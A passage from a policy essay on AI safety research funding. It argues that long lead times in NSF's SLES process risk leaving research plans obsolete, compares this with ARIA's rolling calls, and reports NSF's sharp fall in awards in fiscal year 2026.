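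A more serious risk of delay is that the research plan becomes obsolete. ARIA published its thesis for Safeguarded AI in early 2024 and abandoned a large part of the plan less than two years later because AI had improved faster than expected. SLES took almost that long to get from its first meetings to its first day of research. If NSF had put a plan like ARIA's machine-learning project through the SLES process, much of it could have been obsolete before anyone started work, and three- or four-year grants would then have made it hard to redirect the money.

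The best case for speed therefore supports shortening the stages before a call opens. An agency could keep a call open permanently and review proposals every few months, as ARIA now does. Outside experts could still judge every application, and people who need long grants could still get them. The agency would have to set money aside before knowing how many good proposals would arrive, and employ specialists even in quiet periods. That expense seems worthwhile for a subject that changes this quickly.

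NSF's current reforms only partly address the delay. According to FASEB, the agency plans to issue fewer but broader calls. An AI safety researcher could then apply without waiting for a specialised programme, but would compete with every other subject in the call, since no money is reserved for safety. The agency has also been making far fewer awards. When AAU, an association of leading research universities, counted awards partway through the 2026 fiscal year, NSF's education directorate had made only 45, compared with an average of 500 by the same point in the years from 2021 to 2024.
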